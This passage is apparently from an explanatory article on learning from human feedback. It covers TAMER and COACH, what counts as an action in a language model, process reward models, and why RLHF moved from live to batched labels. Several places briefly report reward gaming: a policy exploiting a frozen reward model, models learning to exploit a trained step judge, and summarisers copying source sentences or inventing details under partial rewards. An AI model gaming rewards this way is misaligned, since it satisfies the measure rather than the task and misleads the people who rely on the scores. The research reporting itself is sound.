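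Two further changes help the trainer see that the feedback is working. First, the agent always takes its most probable action, because people find it hard to judge an agent that mixes its actions at random. Arumugam and colleagues accept that this departs from the theory, which requires random choices. Second, they add a strong incentive to keep the actions' probabilities close together, so that a few presses are enough to change which action is most probable. The original COACH, which they ran on the same compressed images for comparison, had no such incentive and sometimes got stuck repeating one action, whatever feedback it received.

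Two of the researchers acted as trainers, slowing the game to a fifth of its normal speed to give themselves time to react. In 10 to 15 minutes and with fewer than 100 presses, they taught Deep COACH agents to find a gold block in a room and to patrol the edge of the room clockwise. Deep TAMER agents also learned to find the block, but needed many presses before their behaviour began to change. On the patrol task they stopped frequently, and some got stuck turning left and right. The researchers repeated the block task five times and the patrol task three times, after choosing the settings through what they call prolonged but informal tuning.

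The Deep COACH trainers gave feedback less often as the agents improved, and had almost stopped by the end. Most of their early feedback was criticism, whereas nearly all the TAMER trainers gave more praise than criticism. The difference is hard to interpret because both Deep COACH trainers knew how the algorithm worked. Arumugam and colleagues left tests with ordinary users for later research.

### Other methods with similar names

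Several other methods have "shaping" in their names and are easy to confuse with COACH. Reward shaping adds extra rewards to those a task already provides, to guide the agent while it learns. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that these extra rewards don't change the best policy if they are based on a potential, a number the designer gives each state, such as how close it is to the goal. The extra reward for each move must equal the difference in potential between the two states. Any other kind of extra reward may change the best policy.

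Ignoring discounting, an agent that walks in a circle gains nothing from potential-based rewards, because it ends at the potential it started from. Human praise doesn't guarantee this, so agents that add up human scores can learn to go in circles. COACH uses the trainer's score to set the direction and size of the update, rather than adding it to a reward.

Policy Shaping is an approach that Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, put into practice with an algorithm called Advise. The trainer labels actions "right" or "wrong", and Advise treats the labels as evidence about which action is best. If labels are correct with probability C, and an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is a best action is

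C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C at 0.8, an action with two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones has a 94% probability of being right. Advise then adjusts for the labels on the other actions and multiplies the result by the probabilities from a second policy, which the agent learns from the task's rewards. Unlike COACH, Advise gives a label the same meaning however well the agent has been behaving. Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, and Zhang and colleagues report that later researchers validated it with people.

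MacGlashan and colleagues also use "policy shaping" for a trainer's strategy of rewarding partial improvements and criticizing them later. They note that this strategy is unrelated to the Policy Shaping algorithm. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups COACH with Policy Shaping as forms of guidance that leave the reward unchanged. It classes TAMER separately because TAMER replaces the task's reward with a prediction of the trainer's score.

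"Advantage shaping" usually involves no human feedback, although the term sounds closest to COACH. It means adjusting the advantages used to train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The training algorithm calculates each response's advantage by comparing it with other responses to the same problem. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) analyses one adjustment that multiplies the advantages by the proportion of wrong answers. The factor is 0.25 for a problem the model solves in six out of eight attempts and 0.75 for one it solves in only two, so training concentrates on harder problems. The paper shows that this adjustment is effectively equivalent to maximising a different reward.

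Other versions adjust the advantages of individual tokens. *STARE* (2026) multiplies them by positive weights, so a positive advantage never becomes negative. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes a common rule that adds a bonus wherever the model was uncertain about the next token. The names are inconsistent even within this field. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), for example, uses "reward shaping" for a method that changes the advantages of tokens in correct answers.

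## What counts as one action in a language model

TAMER and COACH both attach the trainer's score to an action, so anyone who uses them on a language model has to decide what counts as one action. In Tetris, an action was the placement of a piece, and on the TurtleBot it was 33 milliseconds of movement. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) note in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that a household robot's action could be either a motor command to a joint or a move to another location. With text, people might judge a single token, a sentence or reasoning step, or a whole completed task.

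A person can judge a different unit from the one the policy chooses. On the TurtleBot, one button press applied to many movements. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) define an action as one token but ask people to judge phrases, sentences and complete answers. Credit assignment gets harder the more the two units differ in size.

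| Unit | Can a person judge it as it appears? | Can TAMER compare all the options? | Can COACH use the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning step or passage | Often | No | Yes |
| Whole response | Yes, if the reader can check it | No | Yes, but every token gets the same score |
| Conversation turn | Partly, as some effects come later | No | Yes, with the same drawback |
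| Tool call | Sometimes | Only if the possible calls are few | Yes |

### Single tokens

Tokens work well computationally as actions for both TAMER and COACH. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Such a model normally calculates a probability for every token. A TAMER version could instead predict a score for each token and choose the highest. COACH needs only the probability of the token the model produced.

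A person can seldom say whether a single token is good. If a model answers a question about the capital of Australia with "Sydney", a trainer can mark that word as wrong. But if the answer begins with "The", it could still turn out right or wrong, because that word barely limits the rest of the answer. TAMER needs a trainer who can foresee where an action leads, as a chess teacher can because the position on the board limits what can happen next.

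Another difficulty is that a model can generate text faster than a person can read it. Actual speeds vary with the model, hardware, reader and text, but suppose for illustration that a model produces 50 tokens per second and a person reads 240 words per minute. If a token averages three-quarters of a word, the person reads about 5.3 tokens per second.

| | Tokens in 0.2 seconds | Tokens in 0.8 seconds | Tokens in 10 seconds |
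|---|---|---|---|
| Model writing | 10 | 40 | 500 |
| Person reading | 1 | 4 | 53 |

With TAMER's delay window of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, one press would apply to about 30 tokens. After ten seconds, the reader would be almost 450 tokens behind, so a press would apply to text they had not read.

Slowing the text down to reading speed would fix this, as the Deep COACH trainers did when they slowed Minecraft to a fifth of its normal speed. Text also stays on the screen, so the trainer can click on the faulty word, and the program doesn't have to infer the word from the delay. Reaction time is therefore a smaller obstacle for text than for robots.

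Checking text takes much longer than reading it. The workers in Wu and colleagues' study spent about six minutes on each question, marking errors in an answer of no more than about 100 words. That is at least 3.6 seconds per word, including time spent consulting the source passages.

### A wrong sign in the third line

Suppose a model has to prove that (n + 1)² − (n − 1)² is divisible by 4 for every whole number n, and it writes:

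1. (n + 1)² = n² + 2n + 1.
2. (n − 1)² = n² − 2n + 1.
3. The difference is n² + 2n + 1 − n² − 2n − 1.
4. The n² terms cancel and so do the 1s, which leaves 2n − 2n.
5. The difference is therefore 0, which is divisible by 4.

The third line should have + 2n near the end, and the true difference is 4n. The model wrote a minus sign before the last 2n instead. That sign only becomes an error with the next token, because the model could still have continued correctly with (−2n) in brackets. Line 4 follows correctly from line 3, so a reader who doesn't check every sign may notice nothing until line 5, when trying n = 1 gives 4 instead of 0.

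Suppose the trainer presses −1 when they reach the 0 in line 5, about 30 tokens after the wrong sign. With a decay factor of 0.95, COACH's eligibility trace gives the sign only 21% as much blame as the 0, and less than any of the harmless tokens in between. With a decay factor of 0.9999, the sign gets almost full blame, but so do all the tokens in the two correct lines at the start.

When a TurtleBot turns the wrong way, the trainer sees the ball move towards the edge of the camera's view and presses a button while the robot is still turning. The robot can then turn back. A language model cannot normally delete a token; it can only write a correction further on, and every later token depends on the text that contains the error.

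Delayed faults are common in a long argument or a computer program, and the trainer has to work backwards to find them. Some faults in text are immediately obvious, such as an insult. Robots sometimes have delayed faults too. A robot driving towards a door may look right until it turns around at the threshold.

### Whole responses and conversation turns

Judging the whole response removes the guesswork about what comes next, but it makes TAMER's search impossible. Ziegler and colleagues' models wrote summaries of up to 75 tokens. The number of possible 75-token texts is

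50,257⁷⁵ ≈ 4 × 10³⁵²

TAMER would have to predict a score for every possible text before choosing one. Most of these texts are gibberish, but even if only two tokens were plausible at each point, about 4 × 10²² texts would remain. A computer that scored a billion of them per second would need more than a million years to finish.

One way around this is to generate a limited number of responses and pick the one with the highest predicted score, a method known as best-of-N. This applies TAMER's rule to a shortlist, so the result can be no better than the best response on the list. Another way is to build the response one token at a time. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) treats the complete response as the real action, because that is what the person reacts to, and choosing token by token as an artificial restriction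 that makes the choice manageable.

COACH's formula still works with whole responses. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. For a response y to a prompt x, the update becomes

Δθ = α · f · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The trainer's score f multiplies every term in the sum, so a score of −1 for the faulty proof lowers the probability of every token in it, including those in the correct first two lines. This effect can even out over many responses, because correct lines also appear in proofs that receive positive scores. The formula remains valid, but training requires far more judgements to isolate the faulty part.

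RLHF also usually scores the response as a whole. Lambert contrasts it with training on example answers, which adjusts the model one token at a time. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a way to divide a response's single reward among its tokens without more human feedback. The method divides the reward according to the reward model's attention weights, which control how much each token contributes to that model's calculation. However, a token with a large weight is not necessarily what made a response bad.

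In a conversation, each response is one turn. The model receives nothing new from outside until the user replies, so a turn is the closest equivalent in a chat to a robot's move and the change it causes. A user can judge a turn on reading it, but some of its effects come later. For example, a clarifying question may seem like a waste of time until it leads to a much better answer. Developers usually treat each turn as a bandit problem, which leaves out these later effects.

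### Scoring the steps of a solution

People can also score parts of a response. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) was the largest early test of this in mathematics. Researchers at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to write each step of a solution on a new line. Human labellers then marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels for 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

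The project began with a method that resembled live training. Labellers rated each of several possible next steps, and the solution continued from one they had approved. If all the steps were bad, they could write their own. Lightman and colleagues found this cumbersome. The alternatives were often repetitive, and many solutions got stuck in reasonable steps that made hardly any progress. This phase produced only about 5% of the labels.

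In the second phase, the model wrote each solution in full before labellers saw it, and they read only as far as the first wrong step. In the faulty proof, they would have stopped at line 3 and not had to decide whether line 4 is wrong when it follows correctly from a false statement. The researchers mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but scored highly with their current reward model. Even so, labellers had to read a lot of correct work. In a sample of 150 problems from the dataset's test set, *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) reports an average of 7.7 labelled steps per solution, with errors in only 11.2% of the steps.

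Lightman and colleagues used the labels to train a process reward model, which predicts the probability that each step is correct. They scored a whole solution by multiplying these probabilities to estimate the chance that every step is correct. Eight steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.85, but if one of them drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.17.

They compared this with an outcome reward model, which learns only whether the final answer is right. For each problem, the language model wrote many solutions and the reward model picked one. With the process reward model choosing, 78% of the picks on 500 competition problems were correct. On more than 200 recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the results were:

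| How the solution was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| Process reward model | 72.9% |
| Outcome reward model | 63.8% |
| Most common final answer | 61.3% |

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also ran a more controlled comparison with smaller models. Step labels again did better at every amount of data, but these labels came from the large process reward model because human ones would have cost too much. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues found that the two kinds of feedback led to similar final accuracy on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues attribute their different result mainly to having many more step labels.

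These results show that step labels are good for choosing between finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use the reward model to train the language model that wrote the solutions, so the results don't show that COACH or TAMER would work at the level of steps.

### Marking errors in a passage

Wu and colleagues trained a language model on feedback about parts of its answers. The model answered ambiguous factual questions using passages supplied with each question, and workers marked the errors in one answer per question. When two workers marked the same answer, they often disagreed about exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a given sentence contained one. The researchers therefore used different units for different types of error, depending on what people could judge consistently, and trained a separate reward model for each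 type. For comparison, the same group of workers also judged whole answers in pairs.

| What the reward model predicts | Unit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Part of a sentence | 69.6% |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 77.8% |
| Which answer has less missing information | Pair of whole answers | 70.9% |
| Which answer is better overall | Pair of whole answers | 57.2% |

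Random guessing would be right on about half the pairs, so the model of overall preference did only slightly better than chance. Marking errors and comparing answers each took workers about six minutes per question, although the comparisons required them to look at four answers. Writing an answer from scratch took about 15 minutes.

The researchers then trained the language model with PPO, rewarding it after each part of a sentence, after each sentence, and at the end of the answer. On 200 test questions, workers preferred its answer in 30.5% of cases (61), preferred the answer of a model trained on overall preferences in 24.5% (49), and called the rest ties. That gap could easily be due to chance. However, the model trained on marked passages made fewer errors of fact and relevance.

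A second experiment tested whether giving the reward earlier helps. The model had to continue a piece of text without becoming toxic, and a program trained on human judgements measured toxicity. One version of the model received a single reward at the end, while the other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the fall in toxicity since the previous sentence. If toxicity rises from 0.1 to 0.7 in the second sentence and stays there in the third, those sentences receive rewards of −0.6 and 0. Apart from a constant, the rewards add up to the same total as the single reward, much like the potential-based rewards of Ng and colleagues. The researchers generated four continuations per prompt, took the highest toxicity score and averaged these scores across prompts. The average was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with one reward at the end and 0.081 with a reward for each sentence.

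Feedback on passages has its own side effects. When Wu and colleagues left out the reward for relevance, the average answer length rose from about 102 to 179 because the model copied large parts of the source passages. When they left out the reward for facts, the model gave short, direct answers with many invented details. The developer has to balance the rewards, and a different task may need different units and types of error.

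### From human step labels to automatic ones

Neither project used live feedback, and recent research has also been moving away from human step labels, mainly because they are expensive and laborious to produce. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that this makes labelling by hand difficult to scale up. In *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark for testing process reward models on logic and science, people needed about ten minutes to annotate one entry. At that rate, labelling as many solutions as PRM800K contains would take 12,500 hours, though its mathematics problems may be quicker to check.

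The most common replacement is to continue the solution many times from a given step and count how often the final answer is right. If six out of eight continuations succeed, the step gets a label of 0.75. Math-Shepherd, a method from 2023, made this approach popular. The approach requires a final answer that a computer can check, and a correct answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. In the faulty proof, the task states the conclusion, so most continuations from line 3 would probably end with "divisible by 4", and the wrong line would get a high label.

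The labels also depend on the model that writes the continuations, since a strong model might recover from a wrong step and a weak one might fail after a correct step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) finds that such labels are very sensitive to the choice of model and often unreliable, and that they overrate wrong steps when the model later corrects the mistake. This dependence resembles the policy-dependent human feedback assumed in COACH, but it causes errors when the goal is to judge whether the step itself is correct.

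Researchers are trying to produce automatic labels more accurately or with less computation. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) avoids generating repeated continuations, and reports that its labels train better process reward models than the usual method does. *LeanPRM* (2026) bases its labels on Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof line by line. This extends automatic labelling to proofs without a single final answer. Researchers tested these methods against alternatives they chose themselves, so the size of the improvements is uncertain.

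Human labels are still useful. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a review of the field, reports that automatically generated step labels can still be worse than judgements by people or by language models. Keeping only the labels on which different methods agree can make automatic labels more reliable. People now also check samples of these labels. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses a language model to label the steps of a system that searches for information. The researchers labelled 50 attempts themselves and agreed with the model on 84% of steps, but the sample is small and they had designed the system.

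Process reward models also help in fewer cases than the 2023 results might suggest. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that they typically fail on problems harder than those in the two standard datasets used to develop them. Language models prompted to criticise each step did better. A model trained to judge steps can also make mistakes that a language model can learn to exploit. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) therefore replaces the trained model, where possible, with fixed checks written into the program, such as whether a step's output has the required type.

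### Agents that use tools

Many language models now search the web, edit files, run programs and click buttons on a screen, as well as writing answers. When they do, one action can be a tool call, which is a single instruction to another program. A person can look at the result of a tool call, such as a list of search results or an error message, so these agents resemble robots more than chatbots do.

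An observable result doesn't always show whether the action was good. If an agent deletes a file, the user can see that the file is gone, but may not know whether another program needs it. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that the correctness of a single action is less clear-cut for agents than for steps in mathematics, and that researchers have to estimate it from how the task turns out. *PRO-Step*'s results are more encouraging for simple actions. When other advanced language models checked its labels, they agreed most about the quality of searches and the correctness of answers. But the tasks were short, and 99% of the training pairs of alternative steps came from the first three steps.

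Both older algorithms could in principle use scores for tool calls. COACH would apply its formula to the text of the call. TAMER could compare the options if the agent had only a few buttons to choose from, but a search query or command is text, with an enormous number of possible versions. Some agents ask permission before running a command, which lets the user judge the action before it happens, as Knox, Breazeal and Stone's version of TAMER did.

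The larger problem is the trainer's time. An agent that makes a tool call every ten seconds for four hours makes 1,440 calls, and a person who needed a minute to judge each one would take 24 hours. The TurtleBot made far more decisions, about 1,800 a minute, but the trainer could see what it was doing at a glance, and neighbouring movements were so similar that one press could score several of them. Consecutive tool calls may have little in common. If one press scored both a harmless search and the deletion of an important file, the agent would learn the wrong lesson about one of them.

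Researchers who want human judgements of agents therefore record the work and have people examine it later. *OSReward* (2026) tests how well automatic judges evaluate agents that operate a computer. For this test, six graduate students watched recordings one step at a time and gave each recording a verdict with written reasons. Three people judged every recording that passed an initial filter, and more experienced researchers settled the disagreements. This took about 800 hours of human work and produced a reliable standard for testing automatic judges, but the process was too slow to give an agent feedback during training.

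The same problem arises in long robot tasks. *ARM* (2026) describes a system for teaching robots to handle objects in tasks with many stages. People label recorded samples +1, 0 or −1 instead of marking exactly where each stage begins and ends, and the system uses these labels to estimate progress. In a test with five annotators, this raised the number of samples a person could label in an eight-hour shift from 100 to 250, or about one every two minutes. An automatic version labelled more than 400,000 in the same time.

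## Human time and the move from live feedback to batches

Researchers tried live human rewards on text long before large language models. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes Cobot, a program that took part in LambdaMOO, an online community where people met in virtual rooms and typed to one another. Anyone in the room could reward or punish Cobot with a typed command. The program also counted gestures users already made to one another, such as "hug" and "spank", as weaker signals.

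Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as suggesting a topic, introducing two users to each other or staying silent. It credited feedback to its most recent action. With minutes between actions, the researchers didn't need to estimate reaction times. Some feedback still went to the wrong action, because Cobot also answered users' questions and they sometimes rewarded it for an answer.

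Isbell and colleagues wanted live learning because they saw no way to write rules for when a remark would be welcome, and they expected users' tastes to change. Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and combined the policies of the users who were present. This kept a few keen trainers from imposing their taste on everyone, a problem that does not arise when each TAMER agent has its own trainer.

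Over five months, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every 20 actions. Most users soon lost interest, and 218 of the 254 gave feedback 20 times or fewer. One user, whom the researchers call User M, supplied nearly a fifth of the total. User M liked "roll calls", a word game in which people join in with a statement they agree with, and the policy Cobot learned for this user chose them 99% of the time. For most users, the learned policy stayed close to random.

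The average reward fell as the experiment went on, perhaps partly because a joke becomes tiresome after a few months. But User M and another dedicated trainer also gave feedback less often, even though Cobot had learned what they liked. The researchers conclude that satisfied users see no need to keep rewarding correct behaviour. The Deep COACH trainers also stopped pressing buttons as their agents improved, but they were researchers who stayed until the task was done. Volunteers in a chat room could leave at any time, and those who stopped giving feedback might have been either content or bored.

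### Question answering and stored conversations

In *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) trained a program through conversation with a teacher. The program answered questions about short stories or films by picking from a list of possible answers. In the first experiments, the teacher was simulated, and the researchers found that varying the number of conversations between updates to the program made little difference to the results.

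They then tried an extreme case, in which the program answered a whole dataset of questions and trained on all the feedback before answering again. One method trained the program to imitate rewarded answers. With this method, accuracy on a set of story questions rose from 74% after the first round to 98% after the sixth, even though the simulated teacher withheld the reward from half of the correct answers.

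In a second method, the program learned by predicting the teacher's verbal response, but large batches made it unstable. Its accuracy was 100% after the third round, 30% after the fourth, 100% after the fifth and 29% after the sixth. Once the program answered nearly everything correctly, the next batch contained hardly any criticism, and the program learned to predict the same response every time. Giving equal weight to different kinds of response in training kept accuracy at 97% or above.

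In their experiment with real people, Li and colleagues collected feedback in one large batch. Live updating would have required them to synchronise the copies of the model that served different workers, which they expected to be harder to manage and expand. They first trained the program on 1,000 questions with known answers. Workers on Mechanical Turk then wrote responses to its answers to another 10,000 questions. The best method raised accuracy from 33% to about 44%. The workers gave no scores, so the researchers calculated the numerical rewards from the known answers. The finding that batches work as well as live updates therefore comes from simulation, with a program that only had to choose an answer from a list.

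A chatbot that can discuss anything has far more options. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) used models that chose each word from a vocabulary of 20,000. Over several months, people chatted with more than 40 such models on a website. The researchers stored the conversations and trained new models on them without further contact with users.

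Researchers had several reasons to train on stored conversations. Conversations with people are expensive, so it helps to reuse old ones, even those held with quite different models. A chatbot that learns from the public can pick up inappropriate behaviour, so developers should be able to test each version before release. Stored conversations also let researchers change their definition of success and train again. Jaques and colleagues argue that asking people to press a button for good replies does not scale, and instead inferred approval from signals such as the length of a conversation.

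Learning from stored conversations can leave errors in place that live learning would correct. The researchers used a form of Q-learning, which estimates the value of a situation from the best action available there. With more actions to choose from, it is more likely that one has a badly inflated estimate. Suppose every action is really worth 0 and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of nine estimates, one for each of Cobot's actions, will be about 1.5 on average. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, the highest will be about 4. A live learner would try the overrated word and discover the mistake, but stored conversations may contain no example of its use.

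Jaques and colleagues therefore penalised the new model for departing from one trained on ordinary conversation. For each word a, they added up

r / c + log p(a) − log π(a)

where r is the reward, p is the probability under the original model, π is the probability under the new one and c sets the balance between reward and penalty. Multiplying by c gives the same form as the RLHF penalty described earlier, with c in place of β. Ziegler and colleagues took their penalty from this line of work. A standard part of RLHF thus owes something to research on learning without live interaction.

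When people chatted with the resulting models, the new method did significantly better than earlier methods for learning from stored data. Jaques and colleagues did not compare it with live learning. None of these three projects used TAMER or COACH, so they don't show how either algorithm would perform on text. Two of the teams, both working on dialogue, chose stored feedback for practical reasons, without first finding that live feedback failed.

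### Reducing the human share to under 1%

Human time became a bigger obstacle when researchers turned to agents that need a lot of practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out that in methods such as COACH, the agent learns only while a trainer is giving feedback. They considered this infeasible for Atari games, where an agent may need thousands of hours of experience to play well.

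Their system runs three processes at the same time:

1. The agent acts and updates its policy to earn more predicted reward.
2. A program selects pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and a person chooses the better clip in each pair. It prefers pairs on which several versions of the reward model disagree.
3. The reward model trains on the choices collected so far.

In each Atari game, the agent trained for 50 million time steps, and people made 5,500 comparisons. Each comparison showed two clips of 25 steps each, so people saw at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the total. At normal speed, 50 million steps would take about 926 hours to watch. The training took about a day, with 16 copies of the game running at once, so each hour of training produced about 39 hours of play, more than any single trainer could have followed.

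Comparing clips was much quicker. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to compare a pair, and the experiments needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Christiano and colleagues estimate that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Paying someone the same wage to watch all 926 hours would cost about $6,700.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
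|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning in most games, but the agent never passed the first level of Qbert |
| Backflips by a simulated robot | 900 | Learned to flip, land upright and repeat |
| Moving forward on one leg | 800 | Learned |
| Keeping level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Succeeded for much of the time, but changes of background confused the agent |

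The robotics and Atari results with human feedback come from one run per task. Researchers gave the feedback for the last three behaviours in the table, which had no programmed reward. In ordinary Enduro, where the aim is to overtake other cars, contractors rewarded any progress towards passing one, and the agent trained on their feedback did better than a comparable agent trained on the game's own score.

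Live training was possible on at least one Atari game, as Deep TAMER's results on Bowling show, but Christiano and colleagues chose other games and trained their policies from scratch.

They also kept collecting comparisons while the agent trained. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from the untrained agent. The rest came during training, at a rate that had fallen to half its starting level after two million frames and to a quarter after six million. With the reward model, people did not have to judge every action, but they still had to be available while the agent learned.

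### Two million episodes and 60,000 labels

When Ziegler and colleagues applied this approach to language models, the policy in each main run trained on two million episodes, an episode being one complete piece of text. People provided at most 60,000 labels, each of which identified the best of four texts. Suppose every judgement takes 30 seconds:

| What people judge | Judgements | Hours |
|---|---|---|
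| Every training episode | 2,000,000 | 16,667 |
| Labels for the largest summarisation runs | 60,000 | 500 |
| Labels for the smaller style runs | 5,000 | 42 |

At an assumed 30 seconds per score or label, a person who works 2,000 hours a year would need more than eight years to score every episode, but only three months to produce 60,000 labels. Scoring one text should be quicker than choosing among four, but even if it took a quarter of the time, scoring every episode would take 4,167 hours, more than eight times as long as producing the labels.

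This makes direct scoring expensive, but a large company could pay for it. At 30 seconds per text, a hundred people could finish the work in about 167 hours each. But each policy update in the summarisation runs used 512 texts, so training would have to pause about 3,900 times, for about two and a half minutes each time, while the hundred people scored them. They would also all have to apply the same standards.

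The argument is weaker for the style tasks, in which the model continued a passage from a book in a positive or vividly descriptive way. With 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the trained model's text to the original model's in 88% of cases for positive style and 86% for descriptive style. Training with 20,000 comparisons gave no clear improvement over 5,000. One person could make 5,000 comparisons in about a week, so human time alone does not rule out a live trainer.

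But those 5,000 comparisons trained the reward model, and the policy still needed two million episodes. Each policy update in the style tasks used 1,024 texts. If people had scored 5,000 texts directly, their scores would have been enough for about five updates, compared with about 1,950 in the full run. In a separate test, a smaller model received the correct reward for every text from a program, and its policy was still well short of the best possible result after two million episodes. A different algorithm might learn from fewer scores, but this one could not have learned much from five updates.

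The need for human time is therefore a stronger objection to COACH than to TAMER, because COACH needs a new score from the trainer whenever it learns from new behaviour, while TAMER can use its predictions of the trainer's scores instead.

The calculation explains why people judge only a small share of the text, but not why they do so in batches, since a reward model can also learn from labels that arrive during training. Ziegler and colleagues tried both batched labeling and labeling during training.

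### What live labels added and what they cost

In the online version, labellers judged texts from the current policy while it trained. The program paused training whenever the labels fell behind a schedule that called for three-quarters of the additional labels by the halfway point. The researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during the run. In the offline version, labellers judged only texts from the original model. The researchers then asked labellers which of the two finished models wrote better text.

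| Task | Labels for each version | Online preferred | Offline preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive style | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive style | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives the figure for Reddit summaries as 71% and does not explain the discrepancy. Online labels made no real difference to style but seem to have helped with summaries. Each summary result comes from 1,024 articles or posts, so a lead this large is very unlikely to be due to chance in which texts were chosen.

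Differences between training runs are harder to rule out. In the same evaluation, labellers preferred a Reddit model trained on 30,000 labels to one trained on 60,000 labels 60% of the time. More labels should not make a model worse, so variation between runs could probably produce a gap of that size. On news articles, the online model scored about three points higher on ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary, but the researchers warn that this gap may be largely noise. Online labels did better on both summarisation tasks, though, which is still some evidence in their favour.

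Ziegler and colleagues nevertheless decided to use batches in future work, first because the live software was complex. Label collection, reward model training and policy training all ran at the same time, so a bug in one part broke the whole process. Bugs were also hard to diagnose because the researchers could not easily change one part while holding the others fixed. They often had to switch to the offline version to fix a bug and then switch back.

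The third reason was quality control. A labelling company, Scale AI, supplied the workers and filtered out those who did badly on test questions. In the online version, it had to do this during training, so by the time it identified a poor worker, some of that person's labels might already have influenced the reward model. Problems often became apparent only after a run had finished.

Models trained on 60,000 online labels mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred the Reddit model's summaries to those written by people 96% of the time, perhaps because they could quickly confirm a summary was accurate by checking for copied sentences. Ziegler and colleagues write that online collection made this problem harder to detect. However, their instructions had not told labellers to penalise copying, so slower collection would have helped only if someone had examined the labels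 and changed the instructions.

The comparison may also make batch labelling look worse than it is. The researchers had expected online labels to be essential, so they required the same fast turnaround from labellers in the offline experiments. Those experiments therefore had neither up-to-date text nor extra time for more careful checks.

All three reasons concern the difficulty of running a large project, and none implies that a model learns less from live labels. The TurtleBot's trainer had one robot and no other workers to supervise, so these difficulties hardly arose.

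### Weekly batches for Llama 2

As a compromise, Ziegler and colleagues proposed collecting labels on the current policy's text, training the reward model, keeping it fixed while training the policy, and then repeating the process. Meta followed a similar cycle on a much larger scale for Llama 2-Chat, a chatbot it released in 2023. It collected human comparisons in 14 weekly batches and trained a series of improved models along the way.

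| Batch | Comparisons | Hours at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 46 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 703 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 2,078 |
| All 14 | 1,418,091 | 11,817 |

Many of these comparisons probably took longer than 30 seconds, since a conversation and one response together averaged about 800 tokens. A reward model reduces the number of human judgements needed for a given amount of training, but developers can still use more than a million judgements. Meta found that its reward models kept improving as it added data, with no sign of levelling off.

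Meta needed new batches because each round of training changed the model's responses. A reward model trained on an older model's text can quickly become less accurate on the new text, so Meta gathered comparisons from the latest versions before training the next one. A weekly cycle gave the company time to check the labels while keeping them reasonably up to date.

The comparisons also became harder as the model improved, because labellers more often found two responses almost equally good. Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted their choice 81% of the time when they had marked one response as significantly better, but only 55% of the time, slightly better than guessing, when they had marked it as negligibly better or were unsure. A COACH trainer likewise finds less to praise as the agent improves.

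The 2026 review of transformer models still presents collecting human judgements and training on them as successive stages. Where a program can check the answers, it can reward every attempt without using human time. For qualities that only people can judge, there is still a reason to use the current model's responses, because comparisons of older text may contain no examples of the newer model's mistakes. This also applies to direct preference optimisation, which can learn only from the responses in its dataset.

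### Exploiting a frozen reward model

Between batches, the reward model stays fixed while the policy changes, and training can push the policy towards text that the reward model overrates. Ziegler and colleagues give the policy that would result if training reached the best possible balance between reward and penalty:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

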